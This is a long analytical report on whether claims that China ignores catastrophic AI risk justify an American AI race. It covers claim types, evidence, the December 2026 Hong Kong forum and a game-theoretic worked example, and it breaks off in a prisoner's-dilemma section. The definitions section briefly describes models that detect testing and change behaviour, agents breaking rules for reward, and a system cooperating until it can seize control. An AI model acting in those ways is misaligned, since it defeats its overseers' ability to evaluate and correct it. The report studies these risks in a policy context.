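# Claims that a rival state ignores AI risk, and their use to justify racing

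## The claim, who makes it and the terms it uses

One argument against slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is that a foreign rival will not slow down or does not take the dangers seriously. When Americans make this argument, the rival is usually China, and they conclude that the United States must not hold back. Chinese participants in the debate suspect that Americans who call for caution mainly want to hold China back.

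A typical example comes from a press event in Washington on 10 February 2023, three days after Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing search engine. Sigal Samuel, a reporter for the news site Vox, asked whether the United States should slow AI progress. As reported in *The case for slowing down AI* (2023), Samuel was told that the country could not, because it was in a two-way race with China. One top executive, whom Samuel did not name, did not "believe for a moment" that the Chinese institutions Microsoft competed with would "slow down simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". The executive compared the contest to the Cold War with Russia.

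The general argument is that the rival will not stop, so we cannot stop either. But the word "simply" matters, because the executive was talking about Americans slowing down alone and offered no view on how Chinese institutions might respond to an offer or act under a treaty. The Cold War comparison is awkward here, since Washington and Moscow raced but also signed treaties that capped their arsenals.

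The journalist Robert Wright replied in the newsletter Nonzero. *Fear not the Chinese bots* called this the "Because China" argument and disputed it on two grounds. First, Wright wrote that China was already moving cautiously, citing the columnist Ezra Klein, who had just described new Chinese AI rules as much more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe had in mind. A government that prizes social stability has reason to fear a technology that helps small groups make trouble. Second, Wright thought America could lose by not pausing, if persuasive bots filled its politics, a great many people lost their jobs at once and its society broke down while China held back and remained stable. Wright found this more plausible than defeat by invasion or economic strangulation, which makes rivalry with China a reason for caution.

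The factual reply has held up less well, because Klein was describing a draft. The final rules of July 2023 kept strict controls on content but dropped the draft's blanket requirement for advance licensing, as the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Wright had also conceded that the rules might help keep research under central control, and that Xi Jinping, China's leader, probably wanted to push AI hard in government laboratories. The point about losing holds up better, at least for domestic harms such as polarisation and unemployment. It is weaker for dangers that cross borders, because a cautious country would suffer along with a reckless one.

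### What the terms mean

The dispute is mostly about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a speech. The models that qualify as frontier AI change quickly. GPT-4 qualified when OpenAI released it a month after the Washington event, but stopped qualifying long ago.

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the risk that AI causes deaths or disruption on a mass scale through misuse (such as using a model to make a biological weapon), accident, or loss of control. The term excludes many harms that governments also regulate, such as biased hiring software and chatbots that offend the authorities. Comparisons of the two countries have to keep these categories separate, because a state can strictly police what chatbots say about its leaders while doing little about weapons or runaway systems,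 or the reverse.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The worry rests on how developers train these systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that developers reward a model for doing what they want but learn little from this about why the model does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training, and the differences may appear only after the model is deployed. Frontier models can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes adjust their behavior. The paper cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that present systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

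People who fear loss of control disagree about how it would happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects theories that range from a sudden takeover, in which one system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop, to a gradual process in which people hand over one economic or political function after another.

*Racing* means developing AI faster or less cautiously than one would if no rival were doing the same. Speed alone does not prove a race, because a company that hurries for profit or prestige would do so even if China had no AI industry.

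The most dramatic argument for racing is what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. According to this argument, once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, progress will compound, and a lead of a few months will widen until nobody can close it. The leader will then use that lead to build weapons and defences that make every other military obsolete. The goal is *superintelligence*, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain. The doctrine assumes that whoever builds such a system can keep it under control. People who expect loss of control often accept the rest of the forecast and reject only that assumption, so they conclude that nobody would win the race.

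Much talk of an AI race refers to a milder competition over spreading and using the technology. In its 2025 testimony, *Winning the AI race*, Microsoft told the Senate that the United States and China were competing to spread their technologies to other countries as well as to innovate. Samuel likened AI to electricity because both are general-purpose technologies, and quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who had said elsewhere that it is a little strange to ask who will "get" electricity first. A country could limit its frontier models for a while and still compete over who uses AI widely and well, so it matters which contest a speaker means when warning of losing "the AI race".

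*Slowing down*, also called *pacing* or *pausing*, means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI becomes more capable. A pause is the extreme case, and proposals vary widely in strength. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told Samuel that in an ideal world developers would stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years, let society and safety research catch up, take a modest step forward and then wait again. Katja Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that if you fear someone will build a machine that annihilates humanity, one response is to try to make sure nobody builds it.

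The last basic term is the *safety shortfall*, the gap between the precautions a state or firm takes and those it would judge necessary if it had no rival. If a laboratory would test a new model for three months without a competitor, but tests it for three weeks because one is close, the shortfall is the missing nine or ten weeks. The shortfall is measured against the developer's own judgement, so a careless developer with no rival has none. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races between states, models when a shortfall should appear. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is far behind, that state leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the gap is small, the lagging state will cut corners to gamble for an advantage.

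### How the race framing entered American policy

Talk of an AI race is fairly new. Samuel noted that a Google search for "AI arms race" before 2016 would have brought up fewer than 300 results, compared with about 248,000 in March 2023. Search counts are a crude measure, but public statements show the same trend. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whichever nation led in AI would rule the world, and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030.

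Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), gave an early warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They examined the dangers of an actual race and of the race narrative, in which people talk as though they were in one. These dangers included incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict. They granted that the rhetoric had some basis, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and states were announcing ambitions of global leadership. They also asked how to describe the rush to powerful AI in terms that encouraged collaboration. The paper shared the best-paper award at its conference but does not seem to have changed the vocabulary much.

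By then the argument had already been used against regulation. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress in April 2018, his notes called American technology companies a key national asset and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to Abiri. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *Killer Apps* (2019) that the "AI arms race" narrative rested on a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones. In April 2023 the British institute Chatham House (2023) listed four core assumptions of AI policy, including the idea that AI development is a race among states, and offered counterpoints to that idea.

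The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought AI to the attention of legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to competition and hostility between countries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told senators in July 2023 that AI posed extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two to three years, but also argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values. A speaker who invokes China can therefore also take the danger seriously. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach human-level general AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the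 same year for a sprint to superintelligence ahead of China.

In 2025 the framing moved from testimony into policy. President Trump rescinded the previous administration's AI order, whose safeguards the White House called onerous, and ordered an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that without it the country would lose the AI arms race to China. OpenAI, in its advice on the action plan, said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that a patchwork of state rules would undermine American leadership. Abiri, who collects these statements, calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up oversight now to win the race and plans to fix the resulting problems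 later.

By September 2026, several heads of AI companies were themselves calling for a slower pace, and political leaders responded almost automatically by appealing to the need to win. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

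Legislators in both parties make this claim, although Democrats tend to add that well-designed rules would help America lead. Presidents and their officials also make it, as do executives with products to sell. Among investors, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla voiced concern in 2023 that China might overtake the United States. Commentators such as Aschenbrenner have made the argument at length. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, a critic of the argument, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race* that everybody thinks "if we slow down, China won't", and called this "complete BS". Researchers also study who promotes the framing and why.

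### The Chinese counterpart and the bodies that recur

Chinese officials and state media usually complain that American caution is insincere, and seldom that Americans refuse to slow down. At the United Nations in July 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing the development of others. After Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slowdown, the state-run Global Times described it as a "Cold War playbook" directed at China, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

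The accusation had some basis, because Amodei's essay also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China and so preserve the American lead, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). But someone can want their own side to stay ahead and still sincerely fear the technology, so the request does not show that the fear was a pretence. Americans make the same charge against one another. When Elon Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, Khosla told Fortune (2023) that he "80% suspect[ed]" Musk only wanted time to catch up.

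A few institutions on each side come up often. In China, Xi used study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to set out the Party's line on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. The Foreign Ministry represents China to other governments and responds publicly to foreign proposals about AI. The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and issued the 2023 rules on generative AI, which require companies to file their algorithms and undergo security assessments.

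In the United States, the White House (the president and the president's staff) makes federal AI policy through executive orders and plans. Congress writes the laws, and when executives make the argument about China on the record, they most often do so at congressional hearings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

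### Two inferences

The argument contains two inferences, which speakers tend not to separate. The first is that America should go as fast as it can because China will not slow down. The second is that America should accept weaker safety measures, such as less testing and lighter rules, because it must go fast. Senator Ted Cruz made both in one sentence in 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

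Many people who want America to win accept only part of this. Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, told a Fortune conference in July 2023 that the ability to slow down was "like having brakes on a car", which let the driver go faster safely. Aschenbrenner wanted a sprint, but partly because a large lead would let America use some of it to get safety right. So someone who accepts everything the Microsoft executive said about China still has to show that America should race and, separately, that it should race with less care.

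## Four different things the claim can mean

Speakers often present "China will not slow down" and "China does not take the danger seriously" as one complaint. They are separate claims, and the argument usually includes two more.

The *belief claim* is that the rival does not think catastrophic AI risk is real or serious. The *priority claim* is that the rival sees the risk but ranks growth or power above it. The *refusal claim* is that the rival will not slow down, whatever it believes. The *reliability claim* is that the rival would break or evade any agreement it made. Anyone making one of these claims also has to say who "the rival" is, since a head of state, a regulator and an engineer in the same country can hold different views. For a pause, the few people who could order one matter most.

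### How the claims come apart

The belief and priority claims cannot both be true of the same people, because nobody can rank growth above a danger they do not see. A speaker who says that Beijing thinks runaway AI is a fairy tale, and then that Beijing is knowingly gambling with everyone's lives, must mean different people in Beijing. Both claims would be false of a government that feared losing control of AI and put preventing that first.

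The refusal claim can be true while the belief claim is false. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek writing kernels, the low-level routines that make a model run fast on a chip. Liu predicted that AI would soon write kernels just as well, and that a few companies might end up holding most of society's resources. Liu kept working anyway, since other companies' models would develop all the same: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu's fears were about livelihoods and concentrated power rather than loss of control, but the same reasoning could lead someone who fears loss of control to keep working.

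In the reverse case, a government dismisses the risk but would still welcome a pause because it is behind. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that in January 2026 executives at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up. A country in that position would gain from a freeze that mainly bound the leader, whatever its own view of the danger.

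A government that puts growth first may agree to slow down if the deal adds more growth than the slowdown takes away, for instance by reopening sales of advanced chips. Then the priority claim is true but the refusal claim is false. Conversely, a government that puts safety first may refuse to stop because it expects a more careless rival to build the same thing. Amodei came close to this argument in the Senate in 2023, when he said that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

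Whether a state keeps its agreements varies separately from all of these. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme, whereas another state may turn down a treaty because it expects to have to obey it. A government can sincerely fear loss of control and still cheat on a pause because it fears the other side's cheating more. A government that doubts the risk may keep a pause that it signed for the sake of trade, and one that openly ranks growth first may sign few agreements and keep them all. Leaders who put safety first may be unable to stop their own army or a well-connected company from carrying on in secret.

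### The Hong Kong forum of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which it ran with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Legal Daily's *"2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛"在香港举行* (2026) lists two high-level dialogues and four panels, on subjects that included education and children's welfare. In *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, 谢 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Harry Shum, chair of the host university's council, said the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do. Neither report mentions any dispute about slowing down.

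The South China Morning Post brought the dispute to the public on 3 December, when it reported that Chinese experts had rejected calls by Amodei and by Sam Altman of OpenAI to slow frontier AI. Both executives had just published essays saying that their companies had slowed internal development. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), which draws on the Post's story, quotes Gao Wen as saying "Development is paramount." Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted rules to focus on making systems trustworthy, and to restrict only those that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

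These remarks are evidence against the belief claim, at least for Gao. A system that rewrites its own goals is close to a textbook case of loss of control, and someone who thought loss of control absurd would have little reason to propose a rule for such a system. The evidence is weak, though, because people give up nothing by calling for limits on machines they never expect to exist.

Gao's remarks fit the priority claim best, since "paramount" ranks one goal above others. But the phrase resembles Deng Xiaoping's slogan that development is the hard truth, which Chinese officials have repeated for decades, and a stock phrase is weaker evidence of a speaker's views than an unusual one. Gao may also not be trading safety away, and may think a general slowdown is the wrong tool when regulators can act against dangerous systems directly. None of the four claims describes that disagreement about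 remedies.

Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and moderated the session, warned that even the developers of the most advanced models might find out only afterwards that a model had overstepped its bounds. If so, a rule that restricts only the systems that overstep would often come too late, which strengthens the case for slowing all AI development. The reports do not say that Xue drew this conclusion.

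Gao was rejecting a proposal from the heads of two American companies, not an offer from the American government. But Gao also said that cooperation would speed AI progress, which suggests that better relations alone would not persuade Gao to accept a slower pace. These remarks support a fairly strong claim of refusal about one influential adviser, who cannot commit the state. Yet Kanchwala's headline attributes the rejection to "Chinese Leaders", and the headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) attributes Gao's phrase to "Chinese Experts" in general.

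Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, also rejected the executives' calls, but for different reasons. Gong said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests, and that AI is a human-built engineering system, not an uncontrollable force of nature. This is closer to the belief claim than anything Gao said, because it implies that ordinary engineering discipline will be enough. Gong's model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. That model is hard to reconcile with leaving the pace to the market, since regulators decide when a new airliner may carry passengers. In 2019, Chinese regulators were among the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes.

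Nothing reported from the panel bears on the reliability claim. The panellists did see room for China and the United States to cooperate on safety, and Gong wanted mandatory reporting of AI incidents, with both countries agreeing on what counts as an accident and which ones to report.

The two camps may also be closer than the headlines suggest. Much of the discussion was about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement, and the panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. In his latest essay, Amodei asks for a legal speed limit on it. Gao would restrict systems that can alter their own objectives, which would presumably include some self-improving systems.

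### What counts as evidence

Most of the evidence in this dispute is *cheap talk*, meaning statements whose speaker loses nothing if they are false. Premier Li Qiang told a "Summer Davos" audience that the world risked "losing control" of AI if governments were too slow to regulate it, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. The chair's statement from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, printed in full in Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), calls for AI to remain under human control and urges the world's leading AI companies to develop it prudently. Since the strongest of those companies are American, China gives up less by offering this advice than it might seem to.

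Non-binding statements still carry some information, especially when speaker and listener share some goals, because the speaker then has less reason to lie. Subordinates also hear them, and a Chinese official will find it harder to dismiss loss of control as a foreign fantasy once the premier has warned of it. So speeches like Li's weaken the belief claim a little, but they barely affect the priority claim, because a government that ranked growth first would readily make them too.

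Public statements can also make a government look less cooperative than it is. On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrails America needed were a strong and smart president. Ten days later Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the American and Chinese governments had just held their first AI dialogue.

A *costly signal* is an action that someone who did not mean it would avoid because they would lose too much by taking it. In the 1990s, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds: a state can accept a loss now, or it can tie its hands so that backing out later would be damaging. Anthropic's reported delay is an example of the first kind. Faisal writes that the company put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei also proposed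 a law under which a US safety body could block unsafe jumps in capability. If Congress passed such a law, it would tie Anthropic's hands along with everyone else's, but the proposal alone does not bind the company.

Chinese commentators have asked for this kind of evidence and have mostly not been satisfied. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published before the delay became public, objected that the companies calling for a slowdown were still accelerating in computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days before it called for a pause in June. The first objection is a fair use of the test. A listing is weaker evidence, because a company can want money and also be frightened. A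 sceptic can discount even the six-week delay to some extent, since fixing security flaws protects Anthropic's own property.

Binding rules are better evidence than speeches because they burden a government's own companies, but they show concern only about the harms they cover, so China's rules on chatbot content are weak evidence here. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, although Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. Whether that law restrains frontier models will be better evidence than any communiqué.

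Spending is mainly relevant to the priority claim. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that China's latest Five-Year Plan makes putting AI to use a main strategy for development, and that local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. This shows that China badly wants AI in its economy, but it shows less about the frontier, because a country could fill its factories with existing models while holding back the most powerful new ones. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* offers more direct evidence about laboratories. It found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. That fits the priority claim, but it would equally fit a laboratory whose managers did not believe in the danger.

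The most telling evidence is what people do when caution would put them at a disadvantage. Suppose a Chinese laboratory had a model that would beat its American competitors, but the model failed a safety test. If the government blocked the release, the belief claim and the priority claim would both be much weaker. If the government allowed it, one of the two claims would look likely, but the decision alone wouldn't show which.

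The evidence relevant to the reliability claim is a record of promises kept or broken, ideally on a similar subject. In 2015 Xi and President Obama pledged that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. American officials saw such intrusions fall for a time and later accused China of breaking the pledge. There is hardly any record on AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Both governments announced one after that month's summit. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Kanchwala calls its current status unclear. If the channel opens, it will test both governments,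 because reporting your own accidents to a rival is embarrassing and may give away secrets.

### "Not unless you do"

People who cite China's refusal to slow down rarely say which refusal they mean. A state may refuse to slow down alone, refuse the particular terms on offer, or refuse any terms. In this report, the refusal claim means the last of these, but much of the evidence for it concerns the other two.

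For example, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a September news report, says that both presidents had rejected a slowdown. Its evidence about China is a statement by the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who condemned American "fear-mongering". Guo was attacking the way Americans talked about AI, and the quoted words don't show whether China would accept a joint limit. In July, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) observed that Beijing had "so far shown no sign" of wanting to slow down. That was true, but a petition from AI company employees to the American government had prompted the article, and China had no reason to answer it.

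A government that fears loss of control can have several reasons to refuse a pause. It may be behind, in which case a freeze would keep it in second place. It may object to the terms. In his September essay, Amodei aimed to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible", and Lian Jye Su, of the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, reads Beijing's position as a demand for an equal role in setting international standards. Or the government may expect the other side to cheat, in which case a pause would leave it behind and in danger.

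This is why "not unless you do" is little evidence of indifference. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose you think a rival is equally likely to be indifferent to the risk or worried about it. An indifferent state would refuse to slow down alone perhaps 95 times out of 100, and a worried state that expects its rival to press on would refuse perhaps 85 times. A refusal then raises the probability of indifference only from 50% to about 53%. If the rival instead turns down a mutual slowdown that both sides can check, which an indifferent state would do 90 times out of 100 and a worried one 30 times, the probability rises to 75%. These numbers are invented, but reasonable changes to them would not close the gap between the two results.

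A conditional refusal does not prove concern either. It is easy for a state to say "we will if you will" to a rival that clearly won't. The way to find out whether the state is concerned is to make it an offer it could accept.

The same test applies to Americans. Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that House Speaker Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. That is a reason not to stop alone, but it does not show what Johnson thinks of the danger. In the same week, Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax", which bears directly on what he believes, though the statement also committed him to nothing.

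### Does the reason matter if the behaviour is the same?

Some readers may think these distinctions don't matter in practice. If China keeps training larger models, a system that escapes control is equally dangerous whether China's leaders doubt the risk, gamble on it, or fear it but feel trapped. On this view, America should watch what China does and ignore what its leaders think.

America's choices may change what China does, but their effect depends on which version of the claim is true. If the belief claim is true, the sensible policy is to persuade China by sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour in models, or by having scientists from both countries test the same systems. If the priority claim is true, more evidence will achieve little, and China needs reassurance that caution will not weaken its security or standing. If China is refusing a particular proposal, the remedy is a better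 offer. If China is unreliable, the remedy is verification, such as inspections or monitoring of the large data centres where companies train frontier models.

Choosing the wrong policy can waste years. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, said in September that Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume, pointing to a new Chinese framework that addresses recursive self-improvement. If Wagner is right, lecturing Beijing about the danger mostly tells it what it already knows. Zhang's reporting suggests that lecturing may even backfire, because Chinese analysts tend to look for a commercial or anti-Chinese motive behind such warnings. Washington's incident-alert proposal also offered nothing on chip export controls, the issue Chinese critics complain about most, because the American side kept them out of the talks.

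The objection holds in some circumstances. If a rival would reject every offer, its reasons make no difference to policy, and an official who must decide this month whether to approve a training run may have no time to find out what they are. There is also a practical reason to start with verification while the other claims remain in doubt, since inspectors who can detect cheating do not need to know whether the other side is sincere. But verification does not help with a government that will not sign anything, and it is hard to arrange. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

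## Does a rival's refusal to slow down justify racing?

Even if the refusal claim is true, it does not follow that America should race. A country that keeps going may be going at its own pace, and even when a rival really is racing, it may be better not to chase it. To get from "they won't stop" to "we must race", the argument needs four premises:

1. The rival will race.
2. Whoever builds the most advanced AI first gains a decisive or lasting advantage.
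3. The rival's victory would be worse than the danger that racing adds.
4. Racing improves one's own chances by enough to matter.

People who make the argument tend to defend only its conclusion. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, noticed that advocates of racing treat most of its steps as background assumptions.

### The premises

The best reason to expect a rival to race is that it faces the same temptations as you. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded to a 2025 call to ban superintelligence. The institute noted that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, and warned that if America stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

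The problem with this argument is that it treats the rival's conduct as fixed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a state which holds back makes its opponent less likely to race, because the opponent then has less to fear. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what, since they think no state is ever that certain. But someone who holds the refusal claim in its strict sense asserts that certainty, so it matters how much certainty the argument for racing needs.

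The case for a decisive advantage rests on the dominance doctrine's claim that AI progress compounds. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, extends this claim to computing power. It argues that more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, so an early advantage in chips becomes a lasting lead in AI.

But a state can be first without being far enough ahead to dominate its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with levels of AI progress. AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The runner-up can stay close by stealing the leader's model, training on its answers, or sabotaging the leader's data centres. Katzke and Futerman add in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a decisive military advantage would need a very sudden leap, because a gradual one would give others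 time to catch up or interfere. It would also need a way to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could prevent retaliation. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces. Mateusz points out that America was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose its will.

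A decisive lead is still possible, since AI that rapidly improved itself might advance many levels before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that faster self-improvement also makes loss of control more likely, and if control is lost, no state holds the advantage.

A state can fear a rival's victory more than the technology itself. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an America that is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. America also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If America considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. One reason to consider Chinese dominance that bad, according to Anthropic, is that authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers, and powerful AI may remove that need.

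One argument against racing is that extinction would destroy the winner's country along with the loser's, whereas people who survive a defeat have some chance of recovering. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might burn off the atmosphere, thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, so that nobody would recover. Katzke and Futerman call Compton's position extreme. They argue instead that victory is worth less than it seems, because anyone whose AI can overpower foreign armies can also overpower opponents at home, so winning the race could end American democracy.

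Finally, racing is justified only if it improves a state's odds of winning. Anthropic is optimistic because China is short of chips. It cites an analysis finding that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But speeding up improves the odds only until the rival speeds up too. Then the odds return to where they started and both sides run more risk. A rival can also use spies to benefit from the other side's progress, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project.

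Anthropic's main proposals include tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese firms from training their models on the output of American ones. These measures would slow China's AI development without requiring any American laboratory to be less careful, so someone could support them and still oppose racing.

### A worked example

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how the premises interact. Two evenly matched countries each choose to race or to be careful. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time. A careful winner causes a catastrophe 2% of the time, and a racing winner 10%. A safe victory is worth 100 points to a country, a safe defeat is worth 0, and each country loses K points in a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

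Suppose a country and its rival both race. The country wins half the time and 90% of those wins are safe, so it has a 45% chance of a safe victory. The chance of catastrophe is 10%, whoever wins. If a safe victory is worth 100, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −K, racing is worth 45 − 0.10K.

If the country is careful instead, it wins 20% of the time and 98% of those wins are safe, so its chance of a safe victory is 19.6%. The chance of catastrophe is 8.4%, with 0.4% from its own AI (20% × 2%) and 8% from the rival's (80% × 10%). The expected value of caution is therefore 19.6 − 0.084K. Compared with caution, racing gains 25.4 points from safe victories but raises the chance of catastrophe by 1.6 percentage points. Racing has the higher expected value if 0.016K is less than 25.4, which means K is below about 1,590.

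Racing adds more danger when the rival is careful, because the risk was low to begin with. A country that races alone has a 72% chance of safe victory (80% × 90%), with an 8.4% chance of catastrophe. If both countries are careful, the figures are 49% and 2%. Racing therefore raises the chance of safe victory by 23 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 6.4, so it is worthwhile only if K is below about 360.

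| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is careful** | 49 − 0.02K | 19.6 − 0.084K |
| **Country races** | 72 − 0.084K | 45 − 0.10K |
| **At K = 1,000: careful / races** | 29 / −12 | −64.4 / −55 |

So the rival's behavior determines whether the country should race only when K is between about 360 and 1,590. Below that range the country should race even if the rival is careful, and above it the country should be careful even if the rival races. Each value of K implies a maximum risk of catastrophe that a country would accept to turn a certain, safe defeat into victory. That risk is about 22% at K = 360 and about 6% at K = 1,590. China's intentions should therefore not affect the choice of a government that would accept a risk above 22%, or of one that would refuse any risk above 6%.

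At K = 1,000 the claim does matter, but the country needs to be quite sure of it. Racing is better by 9.4 points if the rival races and worse by 41 points if the rival is careful. If p is the probability that the rival will race, racing is better on average only when 9.4p > 41(1 − p), or p > 81%.

Mistakes in this range do a lot of harm. Suppose both countries have K = 1,000 and each would be careful if the other were. Each wrongly believes that the other is indifferent to the danger and bound to race, so both race. Each gets a payoff of −55 instead of 29, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 2% to 10%.

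Changing a single assumption can reverse the advice. Roussel and colleagues put the chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. With 15% instead of 10%, a country that joins a racing rival gains 22.9 points and adds 2.6 percentage points of danger, so racing is worthwhile only if K is below about 880. At K = 1,000, the country should be careful even if it is certain that the rival is racing.

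If the 10% is restored and defeat means losing 100 points instead of none, the limits rise to about 3,275 against a racing rival and 820 against a careful one. At K = 1,000, the country then needs to be only 24% sure that the rival will race to justify racing itself. Two people can therefore agree completely about China and still disagree about racing, because they differ over how dangerous racing is or how bad defeat would be.

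### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet if both race, both end up worse off than if both had held back. According to the online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the popular argument for racing has this form. The essay summarises the argument as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't." The worked example is a prisoner's dilemma when K is below 360.

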